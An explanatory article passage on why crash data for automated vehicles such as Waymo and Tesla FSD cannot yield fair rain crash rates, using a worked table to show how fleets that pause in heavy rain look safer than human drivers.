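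The records for automated vehicles have a similar gap. Companies report crashes to NHTSA, and a Los Angeles Times analysis of those reports found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars caused no injuries. That finding is about severity, and calculating a crash rate in rain would require the number of miles the fleet drove in rain, which crash reports don't include.

Limitations in Tesla's data and labelling also prevented the company from identifying all crashes with FSD in the same way, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even complete answers would not yield a crash rate in rain.

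Comparing automated fleets with human drivers is harder still, because the fleets stop driving in the worst storms. Suppose both have exactly the same crash rate in each condition, but the fleet pauses in heavy rain:

| Condition | Human miles (millions) | Fleet miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 85 | 85 | 2 |
| Light rain | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Heavy rain | 3 | 0 | 6 |

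Overall, the human drivers have 2.24 crashes per million miles and the fleet has 2.12, a difference of 5%. In rain, the humans have 3.6 crashes per million miles and the fleet has 3.0, so the fleet appears 17% safer although it drives no better. Drivers who switch off FSD when the rain gets heavy would improve Tesla's record in the same way.

A fair comparison would count human crashes only on the streets and during the hours that the fleet drove, and would separate light rain from heavy rain. It would also report how often the fleet stayed off the road, because a company that pauses service in every shower could have an excellent crash rate in rain based on very few miles.

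Crash counts also leave out some of the harm. A robotaxi that stops in a flooded junction for half an hour may not appear in a crash record, because it hasn't necessarily hit anything. Pausing service during a storm doesn't remove every risk to passengers either, because some will make the same trip with a human driver. If that car crashes, the crash counts against human drivers.
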